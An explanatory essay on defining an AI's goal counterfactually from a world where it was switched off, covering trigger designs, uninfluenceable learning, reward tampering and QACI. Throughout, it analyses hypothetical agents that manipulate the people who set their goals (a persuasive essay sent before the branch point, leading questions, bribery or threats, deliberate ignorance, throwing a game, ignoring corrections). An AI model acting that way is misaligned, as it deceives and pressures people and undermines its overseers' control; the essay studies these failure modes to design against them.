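# How an AI Can Shape Its Own Goal Before a Counterfactual Switch-Off

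## Goals taken from a world where the AI was switched off, and the gap in the idea

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, rarely write a system's goal down in full. More often they define it as doing what the system's users prefer, approve of, or would choose after thinking it over. A known weakness of this kind of definition is that the system can change its own goal by changing what people want. One family of remedies takes the goal from a counterfactual world in which a chance event switched the AI off or hid its output. People in that world are never exposed to the AI's later persuasion, so the AI cannot change its goal by persuading people in the actual world after the event. But the two worlds share the same past before that event, so whatever the AI did then shaped people in both.

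### How an agent gains by changing people

Kanwal and Tran observe in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that most alignment methods still treat human preferences as fixed targets. If preferences were fixed, an agent told to satisfy them could score well only by changing the world to suit people. But preferences shift with age, framing, habit and the tools people use, so the agent could also score well by changing what people prefer.

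Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a recommender system that can show a user, Bob, conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob dislikes such content and rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each showing at +100. If the system's score is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, then over any horizon longer than two steps it scores highest by converting him at once and keeping him converted.

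Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences fixes this if he starts out disliking the content. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards influence that people would object to or makes the system so cautious that, in many settings, doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour.

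The same pull appears when an agent has to learn its goal while it works. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, write the value of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) as

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h).$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, $R$ is a candidate goal, and $P(R \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent ends up with goal $R$ after history $h$. The policy affects the history, and the history affects both the score and the goal used to compute it. In the running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer determines the child's goal. Becoming a banker yields 10 and becoming a doctor yields 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal. If asking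 the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever goal results, the child still asks her, because that yields 9 and asking the father yields 1. The child does this even though the penalty makes asking her the worse choice under both goals.

An agent can also score higher by staying ignorant. In Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), an agent gives equal probability to cakes and deaths being the right thing to value, and it can produce one cake or three deaths. It can ask which is right, and it can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking has an expected value of 1, while producing three deaths without asking has an expected value of half of 3, or 1.5, so it does not ask. Armstrong also lists ways a capable agent could get the answers that give it the highest score: questioning people when they are tired, asking leading questions, bribing or threatening a respondent,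 or taking over the communication channel and answering its own questions.

### A goal from the other outcome of a random draw

The short essay *Optimisation in manipulating humans* gives defining human preferences counterfactually as the natural countermeasure, but adds that nobody has made it fully clear how to do this. If the definition is what people would have wanted "without the AI", it is unclear when the AI's absence begins and why it is absent.

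Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, gave a method that avoids most of this. The designers first pick a random event that the AI cannot manipulate, such as a chaotic physical process, or a past result that someone recorded but has not yet revealed. They then arrange for the event to determine something important. For an oracle (an AI that only answers questions), the event might determine whether a device erases the answer before anyone reads it. Finally, they define the counterfactual as the case where the event comes out the other way. They can make the ordinary outcome almost certain, provided the other one stays possible.

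An actual random draw is useful because the counterfactual world becomes one of its possible results. What people would judge in that world is then a question of ordinary conditional probability, which any competent predictor can try to answer. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* uses the same device to supervise an AI with little human time. Before each decision, the system flips a coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%, and it consults a human if the coin lands heads. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say given heads. In the designs that follow, the rare outcome is that the AI is switched off, rather than that a human is consulted, but the prediction is conditional on that outcome in the same way.

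In a comment on Armstrong's post, the researcher Nate Soares objected that such counterfactuals amount to causal decision theory, which rates an action only by what it causes. Armstrong answered that he intended them for outside events, possibly past ones, that could have gone differently, and not for weighing the agent's own choices.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gives an exact form of the requirement that the AI "cannot manipulate" the event. Let $I_X$ be 1 if event $X$ happens and 0 if it does not. Given any history so far, the expected value of $I_X$ must be the same whatever policy the agent follows from there. A sealed coin toss meets this requirement. But the requirement constrains only the probability of the event, not what the agent may do to the people who will be living in the world when the event happens.

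### The history that both worlds share

The following terms apply to all the designs. The *trigger* is a chance event that would switch the AI off or hide its output. The *branch point*, written $b$, is the moment when two possible worlds begin to differ: the *off-branch* world, where the trigger fires, and the *on-branch* world, where it does not and the AI goes on acting. Everything before $b$, including the AI's own actions, is *shared history*.

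```
                            trigger fires: OFF-BRANCH
                          / AI off; people reach a judgement --> sets the goal
start -- AI acts -- ... -- b
                          \ trigger does not fire: ON-BRANCH
                            AI goes on acting and earns its score by that goal

|---- shared history ----|
```

The *default policy* is the behaviour that the designers imagine for the AI in the counterfactual world. It is usually to do nothing, in which case it is also called the null policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to whoever wears one. If the robot is scored on both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, because that raises its expected score from 149/300 to 99/100. Their fix replaces "the customer has a wristband" with "the customer would have one if the robot had always checked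 ID". The default policy here is to always check ID. It would be a poor way to run the door, but it is used only to determine whether the customer would have a wristband.

Now let $T_b$ stand for "the trigger fired at $b$", let $J$ be the judgement that people eventually reach, and let $a_{<b}$ be the AI's actions before $b$. Let $s$ be the state of the world at the branch point, including what people believe and feel. The AI's goal is $g$ with probability

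$$P(J=g \mid T_b, a_{<b}) = \sum_s P(J=g \mid T_b, s)\; P(s \mid a_{<b}).$$

The trigger does not appear in the last factor, because a random draw carries no information about the state of the world just before it. The recipe provides protection because the AI's on-branch actions after $b$ do not appear on the right-hand side. Those actions happen in a world where the trigger did not fire, so off-branch people never encounter them.

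The earlier actions $a_{<b}$ do appear, through the state $s$. Conditioning on the trigger fixes the result of the draw but does not change what happened before it. If the AI spent a month talking to people before $b$, people in the branch where it is switched off remember that month too. So even if the AI cannot tamper with the trigger, it may still be able to tamper with the judgement conditional on it. Armstrong's short post does not discuss the AI's conduct before the event. Whether the AI can influence the judgement in this way therefore depends on when $b$ falls. If $b$ precedes the AI's first action, $a_{<b}$ is empty and the learning is uninfluenceable. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* informally describes this as the outcome depending only on an outside fact the agent does not control. Other designs branch later, and some repeat the trigger at every step.

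### A worked example

Suppose people are undecided between two goals, A and B. From what it can do after the branch point, the AI will be able to score 10 if the goal turns out to be A and 100 if it turns out to be B. Left alone, off-branch people would settle on each with probability 1/2. If the AI is still running after $b$, its expected score is

$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 100 = 55.$$

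The AI also has a message, perhaps a very persuasive essay, that makes anyone who reads it choose B.

| What the AI does | Chance that off-branch people choose B | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no message | 1/2 | 55 |
| Sends it before $b$ | 1 | 100 |
| Sends it after $b$ | 1/2 | 55 |

The AI gains 45 points by sending the message a minute before the branch point, because the message then reaches the people whose judgement sets the goal. It gains nothing by sending the same message after the branch point, when the message persuades on-branch people, whose opinion does not set the goal. The AI would send the early message even if doing so lost it 44 points, like the child who pays to ask the mother.

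Making the trigger rarer does not help. Let it fire with probability $\varepsilon$, and let $q$ be the chance that people choose B if it does. Then

$$P(J=B \mid T_b) = \frac{P(J=B \text{ and } T_b)}{P(T_b)} = \frac{\varepsilon q}{\varepsilon} = q.$$

The $\varepsilon$ cancels, so the early message moves $q$ from 1/2 to 1 and the expected score from 55 to 100 whether the trigger fires one time in two or one time in a billion. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same division to make an agent act as if some event could never happen. They weight each history by whether the event is absent from it, then divide by the total weight, so the event's own probability cancels.

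An AI has reason to prepare for a one-in-a-million world in which it is switched off, because that world sets the standard by which it is scored on-branch, where it almost certainly ends up. The AI receives its reward on-branch and gets nothing if the trigger switches it off, so before the draw its expected gain from the early message is $45(1-\varepsilon)$. A rarer trigger therefore makes the message slightly more worthwhile. If the AI could receive its reward only in the unlikely world, the expected gain would be 45 millionths of a point.

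The size of $\varepsilon$ does matter for another reason. In a reply to Armstrong, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned against conditioning on extremely unlikely events. A predictor that has to explain such an event may adopt strange hypotheses about the world, and people who see the event happen may behave oddly too. He wrote that if a button that works 99.999999% of the time fails, they will probably panic and turn the machine off. A tiny $\varepsilon$ can therefore distort the judgement that people reach off-branch, changing the 1/2 in the example to some other number, but it doesn't stop the AI from pushing that number towards 1.

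The example also assumes that scores under A and B lie on a common scale, since the expected score of 55 comes from adding the two together. But the two goals don't determine how many A-points a B-point is worth. If we divide every B-score by 20, the AI can get 10 under A but only 5 under B. Its expected score without a message is then 7.5, and it does best by sending a message that makes people choose A. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* states more generally that rescaling the candidate goals makes no difference while the AI cannot affect people's values, but changes which values it favours once it can.

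Choosing the scale so that the AI could earn equal reward from either goal would remove the gain in this example. But designers would have to know in advance how well the AI could do at each goal, and that seems a lot to ask when the AI is more capable than they are. The problem also extends beyond this one scale. Armstrong and colleagues prove that whenever an agent can shift its learned goal on average, the candidate goals can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy is certain to do worse, by every one of those goals, than another available policy.

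### Incentive and side effect

The discussion so far concerns the AI's *incentive to influence*, which it has if changing the people who define its goal would raise its score on that goal. Even without this incentive, the AI can easily change those people in the course of doing something else, so a design that removes the incentive may not prevent the influence.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes the distinction precise. It represents a decision problem as a graph whose arrows show cause and effect, running from the agent's decision through other variables to its utility. The agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. This definition excludes side effects, in which every optimal policy may push a variable in the same direction even though the variable doesn't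 affect the agent's utility. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) notes that the agent cannot influence a variable if no path runs to it from the decision.

In the A/B case, the graph separates three situations. Before $b$, a path runs from the message through off-branch people's judgement to the score, so the AI has an incentive to influence that judgement. After $b$, no path runs from the message to off-branch people, so the AI can't affect them. It can still affect on-branch people after $b$, but their judgement no longer sets the goal. The AI may change them by accident, or on purpose for ordinary reasons such as getting their help. The counterfactual definition removes one reason to manipulate people, namely that they decide what counts as success.

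In a recommender system, this approach can remove the incentive to change users' opinions, but it doesn't guarantee that their opinions stay the same. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a user with their original opinions would have made, instead of the clicks it actually gets. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's critique of this idea, *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), gave an example. The system lines up five posts, and at each link the user either clicks or leaves. The user has a 50% chance of clicking a cat post and only a 40% chance of clicking a panda post, but anyone who reads a panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts about 0.97, so a system rewarded for actual clicks shows pandas. A system rewarded according to the user's original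 opinions values the five panda posts at about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats and has no incentive to make users fond of pandas. But if every available post changes the reader's mind about something, the user's opinions will change however the system counts clicks.

Armstrong and Gorman give a harder example, in which a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive, flashy sword. The new player loses, concludes that the sword decided the match, and buys one. To remove the system's incentive to change how the player ranks the items, the designers score it on what the player would buy given their original ranking. But the match also teaches the player about the game, and the score still depends on that knowledge. The fix works if knowledge and rankings vary independently, but Armstrong argues that if they are correlated, the system can learn to behave just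 as if it were trying to change the rankings. Everitt and his co-authors agreed in reply that a system can influence a variable even when it has no incentive to, and said they had added "instrumental" to their term partly to mark this distinction.

How much the side effects matter depends on how easily people are harmed by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily harm it, and *stable* if undirected action is unlikely to. Their example of something that is both is a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Removing an agent's incentive to disturb something makes the agent safe only if that thing is stable. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people think for themselves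 and are influenced in many directions, but they call proving stability an open challenge.

An AI with no incentive to influence the choice between A and B would not search for an essay that makes everyone choose B. It would still answer questions, make recommendations and explain things before the branch point, and some of that could sway undecided people toward A or B. Whether these effects cancel out or add up depends on how stable people are, and the choice of trigger does not change that.

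## Branching before the agent's first action

Some designs place the branch point before the AI's first action, so the AI has no shared history to exploit. One way is to imagine that the AI had behaved differently from its first step. Another is to refer to a judgement that people made, or could have made, before anyone launched the AI.

### When an agent can change what it learns

As before, a learning process gives each candidate goal $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$ after each complete history $h$. Armstrong and colleagues call a process *uninfluenceable* if these probabilities come entirely from facts about the environment. There must be a rule $\eta$ that gives each goal a probability in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

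$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions affect $h$, and so how much it learns about which environment it is in. But they do not appear in $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$, so the agent cannot change which goal is right in a given environment, and it learns its goal as it would any other fact.

A process is *unriggable* if no policy shifts the learned goal on average. Formally, the expected goal

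$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, and must stay independent of the policy from any later point in the history too. If some policy can shift it, the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not hold. The child who asks a parent for a career shows the difference, because the answer depends on what the child believes about the parents.

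| What the child believes | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, each says "banker" with probability 1/2, so the child can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The goal is then banking if the child asks the mother and medicine if the child asks the father. No rule $\eta$ can assign that environment a goal that fits both outcomes, so the process is not uninfluenceable.

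This gap can cause harm. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win with whichever side it gets. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two goals but not the sides, so that it will aim to lose. Each goal still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable, but the agent presses the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes a similar case in which an agent is waiting for a human to confirm its goal. If the human is slow, the agent can pick a goal at random and start pursuing it.

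Unriggability guarantees that no other policy is certain to do better than the agent's best policy by every candidate goal. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process has the same expected goals as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The equivalent process can have strange goals. For the child whose parents answer independently, the goal is $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ if both parents would say "banker" (where $R_B$ rewards banking and $R_D$ medicine), and an even mixture of the two rewards if they would disagree. Since expected goals determine the best policy, the chess player still throws the game when the uninfluenceable equivalent replaces the original process. An uninfluenceable process stops the agent from changing its goal, but designers still have to choose the rule $\eta$ well.

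### Imagining a different policy from the start

Armstrong proposed a general way to choose $\eta$ in 2017, and Armstrong and colleagues give it in a form that works for any learning process. The designers pick a default policy $\pi_0$ and define

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

For each environment it thinks possible, the agent considers the histories that could result if it followed the default policy from its first action to its last. The original learning process gives a goal, or a spread of goals, at the end of each history, and the formula averages them. The agent then weights the result for each environment by how likely that environment is, given what it has actually seen, so its real actions affect only the weights.

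In the career example, the default policy could be to ask the mother. If she would say "banker", the right goal is banking, even if the child instead asked the father and he said "doctor".

Armstrong and colleagues explain the method with a reward written on a note in an envelope. If they tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote an hour ago, it cannot influence its goal. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. Their third instruction is to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if they had not turned the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but that note is no evidence of what would have been there if the agent had stayed off.

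The third instruction has an advantage over the first because it gives people another hour to think. They can make their judgement after the agent's launch without the agent being able to influence them.

This design needs no random trigger. The agent has to use its model of the environment to work out what would have happened if it had not been turned on, whereas a design with a trigger conditions on one result of an actual random draw. The counterfactual is precise in the formal model because every history has a first step. In practice, someone also has to specify why the agent stayed off, because a team whose project had lost its funding might write a different note from a team that had decided to wait a week.

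### The two parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a grid of twelve squares. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. A pile of money one square north of the start is worth 10 if the agent's goal is banking, and a stethoscope one square south is worth 1 if its goal is medicine. Each turn reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent asks a parent by stepping onto that parent's square. If it asks neither, its goal remains an even mixture of banking and medicine.

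The experiment compared two agents, each trained 1,000 times with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if it followed its default policy of walking east to her. In the scores below, the mother's answer counts as the correct goal.

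| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Score | Counterfactual agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her | 5.0 |
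| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the standard agent knows her answer in advance but still has to walk over and ask, because its goal changes only when it does. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them, because while it is undecided it counts taking the money as worth half of the banker's 10, or 4.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the step. By the mother's standard, the money is worth nothing, so the agent ends up with -0.1.

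When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and it expects to score 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and in those cases it pursues the wrong goal and scores −0.3, which lowers its true average to 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother because only her answer bears on its goal. If the parents always agree, either parent's answer is enough, and the two agents behave alike.

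In the experiment, the method removes pointless questions, deliberate ignorance and convenient choices of whom to ask. The experiment doesn't test whether the mother is a good judge, because Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that her answer is correct. The parents' answers are also fixed in advance, so the agent can choose whom to ask but cannot influence the answer. A real mother's answer might depend on how the agent asked, and then even the counterfactual agent would have to work out what she would have told the default policy.

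### Rewinding to the first step

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to an agent whose reward function users keep updating while it works. The agent maximises the reward function users would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, rather than the one it currently has.

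In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects this mistake if the agent visits. The agent can also step onto two squares that switch the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. If the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, an agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have given it a reward function for diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

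A great deal depends on when the safe policy is supposed to have started. If it starts now, everything the agent has done so far belongs to both worlds. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix starts it at the beginning. At each step, the agent samples the counterfactual reward functions $\tilde\Theta_1, \dots, \tilde\Theta_m$ from

$$P(\,\cdot \mid s_1, \Theta_*, \pi^{\text{safe}}),$$

where $s_1$ is the state of the world at step one, $\Theta_*$ is the reward function the user really intends, and $m$ is the last step. The present state is not among the conditions. An agent at step 500 therefore imagines having followed the safe policy since step 1, and its 499 real actions have no effect on the user it imagines. Conditioning on $s_{500}$ would have made all of those actions shared history, which is the difficulty with default policies that start from the present moment.

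The agent's real past still matters as evidence, because the agent infers $\Theta_*$ from everything it has observed, including how the user has responded to it. If it has talked the user into liking rocks, and its model is correct, it will discount the user's new taste, so it expected to gain nothing from persuading them. But if its model underestimates how persuasive it is, it will mistake some of the effect of its persuasion for evidence about what the user wanted all along. Early influence can then affect the goal even though the agent had no incentive to exert it.

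Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only possible reason to influence its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Their result assumes that the reward function scores only states of the world, has no direct effect on those states, and carries no information about how the world works. This incentive is often welcome, since an agent should want to learn its task, but it could also lead an agent to interrogate its user by force.

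The agent may also ignore its users' corrections. If it does something that appals a user, the user's correction may not count, because a user who had watched the agent follow the safe policy would have seen nothing to correct. Everitt and colleagues suggest that users could keep the power to replace the learning process itself, for example with one that adopts the current reward function. The agent could plan as if no such replacement were coming, which would leave it no reason to resist one. Once users exercise that power, though, the agent's goal comes from people who have experienced its actual behaviour.

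### QACI: a question nobody asked

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", is a plan from the alignment research group Orthogonal. It takes its judgement from a period that ended before the AI's launch. Leake explains the plan through a conversation between anime characters in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*.

Before the launch, a computer generates a large file of random data, perhaps several gigabytes, and a user opens it. The file contains only noise, and the user does nothing further. If it had contained a readable question, the user would have spent about a week on it and saved an answer. The AI's goal depends on what that answer would have been. The file is large and random so that it can serve as an address, since the same sequence is unlikely to occur anywhere else.

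Leake and Persson turn this into mathematics. Their formulas range over all the universes that a computer could simulate and search them for the file, $q$. To locate it in a state of the world $w$ means finding two programs. The first, $f$, splits the world into the file and everything else, which they call $\tau$. The second, $g$, puts a world together from $\tau$ and any file of the same length:

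$$f(w) = (q, \tau), \qquad w' = g(q', \tau).$$

Here $q'$ is a question such as "return a good scoring of actions", and $w'$ is the world in which the user finds that question in place of the noise. To check the swap, applying $f$ to $w'$ must return $q'$ and the same $\tau$. Many pairs of programs will pass this check, so the formulas favour simple, fast pairs that produce a $w'$ whose past closely resembles that of $w$. To help identify the right world and date, the designers also supply two other datasets, which might include a copy of Wikipedia. They record one before generating the file and the other after generating it but before the launch.

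The formulas then run $w'$ forward in time and search for an answer. A valid answer begins with a signature, a long code computed from the answer and the question together, so that the search doesn't accept an unrelated file. In the answer, the user may request another interval with a new question. A user can therefore pass notes along a chain of imagined weeks, or set up a network of them so that work can continue in the others if an accident stops the user in one. Eventually some user returns a formula that scores the AI's possible actions. The AI looks for an action with a high score, outputs it, and stops.

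The AI can't causally change the answer, because the week in question ended before the AI was launched. Leake proposes to formalize this by requiring the AI to come causally after the user's answer. Leake and Persson's formulas do this less directly, by requiring the second body of data to come after the question file, without locating the AI itself.

Leake also points out that if the AI could choose the questions, it could pick one that manipulated the imagined user into giving whatever answer made its job easiest. So the designers fix the first question, and the user writes all the later ones.

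The AI's goal also depends on finding the right user, and later events can interfere with that search. Leake points out that an AI active after the interval could fill the world with correctly signed answers of its own, which the search might find instead of the user's. The formulas therefore give priority to the match that comes soonest after the question. This helps against forgeries made years later, but someone might launch a dangerous AI during the imagined week itself, and Leake leaves this as an open problem.

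### Definitions as historical facts

A simpler version of the same idea treats the definitions in an AI's goal as historical facts. Suppose an AI's job is to supply chocolate. If its goal refers to what people meant by "chocolate" before they switched it on, the AI gains nothing by persuading them to apply the word to something cheaper. The note that someone wrote an hour ago works the same way.

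This requires that the facts already exist. One commenter on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* thought that many everyday preferences already exist, such as wanting to have a nice time and to stay in control of one's AI systems, but doubted that people's preferences about the distant future are detailed enough for an AI to act on. Another replied that those preferences are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs, and that the most natural interpretation of the algorithm would reveal them. The first answered that people make such preferences coherent only by reflecting on them, so the coherent preferences result from reflection and cannot explain how people behave now.

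If the first commenter is right, an AI that looks for people's long-term goals at the moment of launch will find little. It has to work out what they would conclude after reflection, and somebody must decide the conditions for that reflection. Armstrong made the related point in the same discussion that everyday preferences stay the same across many counterfactual situations, while ambitious ones depend much more on the details. QACI specifies a particular user, a particular week and as many repetitions as the user wants, and a different user might well reach different conclusions.

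### The price of consulting people who never met the AI

The people whose judgement counts may be wrong in ways they would later have recognised. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) addresses both this problem and the danger of letting the agent influence people's judgement. Hibbard worries that an agent rewarded for pleasing people might simply operate on their brains. He proposes rating each possible future by the values people have before the agent acts. The agent takes its model of each person at that time, lets the modelled person explore a simulation of the future, and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. Because the ratings come from these earlier models, the agent gains nothing by changing people later.

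But Hibbard also says that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve their old values, and he asks whether anyone today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. So he has the agent relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. After the first update, the agent consults people who have already lived with it, and whatever it did to them is now part of the shared history. Hibbard makes the updates automatic, so the agent does not choose them to serve its current goal. However, the agent's goal now changes over time, which creates other difficulties.

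Leake gives a different reply to the worry about locking in old values. A reasonable user would ask the AI for a world in which people can keep reflecting on and choosing their values, not one that enforces the tastes of a particular year, and people do want to lock in that freedom. This would be a good reply if every user were reasonable in this sense, but the plan gives a great deal of power to whoever is at the computer that week. Orthogonal accepts this in *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, saying that giving the user this power is the purpose of the plan.

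Off-branch people also never learn what the AI could have taught them. This matters less when the knowledge only affects how to achieve their goal. If they want people to be healthy, the AI can use a medicine they have never heard of. It matters more when a discovery would have changed what they wanted. Suppose they chose goal A because they believed that a certain kind of animal could not feel pain, and the AI later finds that it can. The on-branch public may change its mind, but the off-branch public never learns of the finding.

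The designers could have the AI tell them about the discovery, either in the question or in the simulation they explore. But then the AI is again giving information to the people who set its goal. It could choose what to mention, or steer them towards futures that look better in a short tour than they would be to live in. Leake avoids this by keeping the AI out of the questions, but the user then has to manage without its advice.

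The counterfactual reward function is also hard to predict. Everitt and colleagues note that if the processes that produce this function are stable and work the same way in both worlds, the agent can learn what the function would have been. But the longer the agent acts, the less the actual world resembles the one in which it never acted, and the less the agent can learn from actual users about what they would have been like in that world.

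Suppose people favoured A when the AI was launched, and that without the AI they would have had a 10% chance each year of switching to the other goal, for reasons that leave no trace in the actual world. The AI should then give B a probability of

$$\tfrac12\left(1 - 0.8^{\,n}\right)$$

after $n$ years. That is 10% after one year, about 34% after five and 45% after ten. Take the earlier scores of 10 for achieving A and 100 for achieving B, and suppose the AI has to choose between them without finding out which is right. After a single year, pursuing A has an expected score of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, while pursuing B has an expected score of $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. The AI switches to B, although people probably still want A and it has manipulated no one.

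Designers can limit this by fixing a date for the judgement, for example by using what people would have written within an hour of the launch. The agent then doesn't have to reason about a more distant world as the years pass, although some of the evidence may disappear. But the judgement goes out of date. Everitt and colleagues instead score each step by the reward function that users would have supplied by that step if the agent had followed the safe policy. The agent's goal then keeps up with the users' opinions in that hypothetical world, and the agent has to keep predicting those opinions.

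An uninfluenceable learning process also requires designers to define its terms carefully in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Even "asking a parent" requires defining what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. A mistake in those definitions is hard to correct later, because the agent may treat the correction as an event that would not have happened under the default policy.

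### Influence from before the launch

The formal models start with an agent that has not yet acted. In practice, developers train and test an AI system before launching it, often by having it talk to people, and those people may have used other AI systems for years.

The actions of those earlier systems help determine people's state at the branch point, just as the AI's own early actions would. But the new AI can't change what they did, so its learning remains uninfluenceable by the definition. Whatever the earlier systems persuaded people of is another fact about the environment. The definition rules out influence on the judgement by one agent, but not by others.

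Some of that influence has nothing to do with the new AI. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms affect their users' emotions in order to get more "likes". If so, the people an AI consults may be angrier or more anxious than they would otherwise be, which will affect what they want. But the algorithms were optimising for likes, not for a future AI's goal, so there is no particular reason for their influence to favour goals on which that AI can score highly. It biases people's judgement much as newspapers or advertising do.

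Hibbard's design lets AI systems influence people before the final agent takes its first action. The agent needs an accurate model of people before it may act, so many surrogate agents first talk to people while a separate system watches and learns. Each surrogate talks to only one person and never to other surrogates, so none can model society as a whole. Hibbard argues that this keeps them from becoming as dangerous as a system that knows everyone. But a surrogate can still change the mind of the person it talks to, and the final agent takes its values from those same people. If all the surrogates run the same program, they could push everyone in the same direction without communicating with each other.

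The danger is greater if an earlier system cares what the later one will do. For example, a company might test an AI for a month, then launch it with whichever of the two goals, A or B, its testers would have chosen if the AI had stayed off from launch day. If the AI's score includes what it achieves after the launch, it gains by sending the testers the persuasive essay during the test month, as in the earlier example. The branch point comes before the AI's first action only because the company counts its actions from launch day.

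If instead the AI's score covers only the current test conversation, it has no reason to send the essay to influence its later goal. It may still sway the testers, either by accident or because training has rewarded it for being agreeable or convincing, and their opinions carry over to launch day.

The company could count the first training conversation as step one and imagine a default policy of silence from then on, without ever having to carry it out. The counterfactual would then exclude the influence of the AI's own training, but not that of its predecessors. To exclude that as well, the company would have to ask what people would want if nobody had deployed the earlier systems either, which means imagining several more years of counterfactual history. Or it could follow QACI and use an interval recorded before those systems came into use, but the resulting judgement would be older by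 the same number of years.

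## A chance failure of the signal that turns the AI on

If a random draw decides whether the AI starts at all, the branch point comes before the AI's first action. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes one such design, in which the "on" signal travels along a wire that passes through an unstable gas. The gas has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal, in which case the AI stays off.

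Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact against a world where the signal that turns it on fails by chance. Their AI has an ordinary task, such as filtering spam, and loses points according to how much the world with the AI running differs from that one. Designers could also use the signal to set the AI's goal, by telling it to pursue whatever people would decide they wanted if the signal had failed. If people in that world leave the AI off, it never runs there and can't influence what they decide, so the learning is uninfluenceable.

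### What people do when the launch fails

Armstrong and Levinstein note that people may not react to the failure as the designers would like. People may decide that their probability estimates were wrong, or try to turn the AI on again.

The doubt would be quite reasonable. Suppose engineers calculate that the gas blocks the signal one time in a million. They also admit a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have misunderstood the equipment so badly that the launch is bound to fail. If the AI doesn't start, the probability that they misunderstood is

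$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.000001} \approx 0.999.$$

They should now be almost certain that something is wrong with their picture of the world. They might look for sabotage, or suspect that the AI is running and hiding. They would then be describing the AI's proper goal in the middle of an emergency.

A second attempt at the launch does more damage. Suppose people restart the AI an hour later with the same definition of its goal. The restarted AI is running in the off-branch world, among the people whose judgement sets that goal. If they are undecided between goals A and B, worth 10 and 100 points to it as before, it gains by sending them the persuasive essay. If people restart it with probability 0.9, the chance that they choose B is

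$$0.1 \times \tfrac12 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.95.$$

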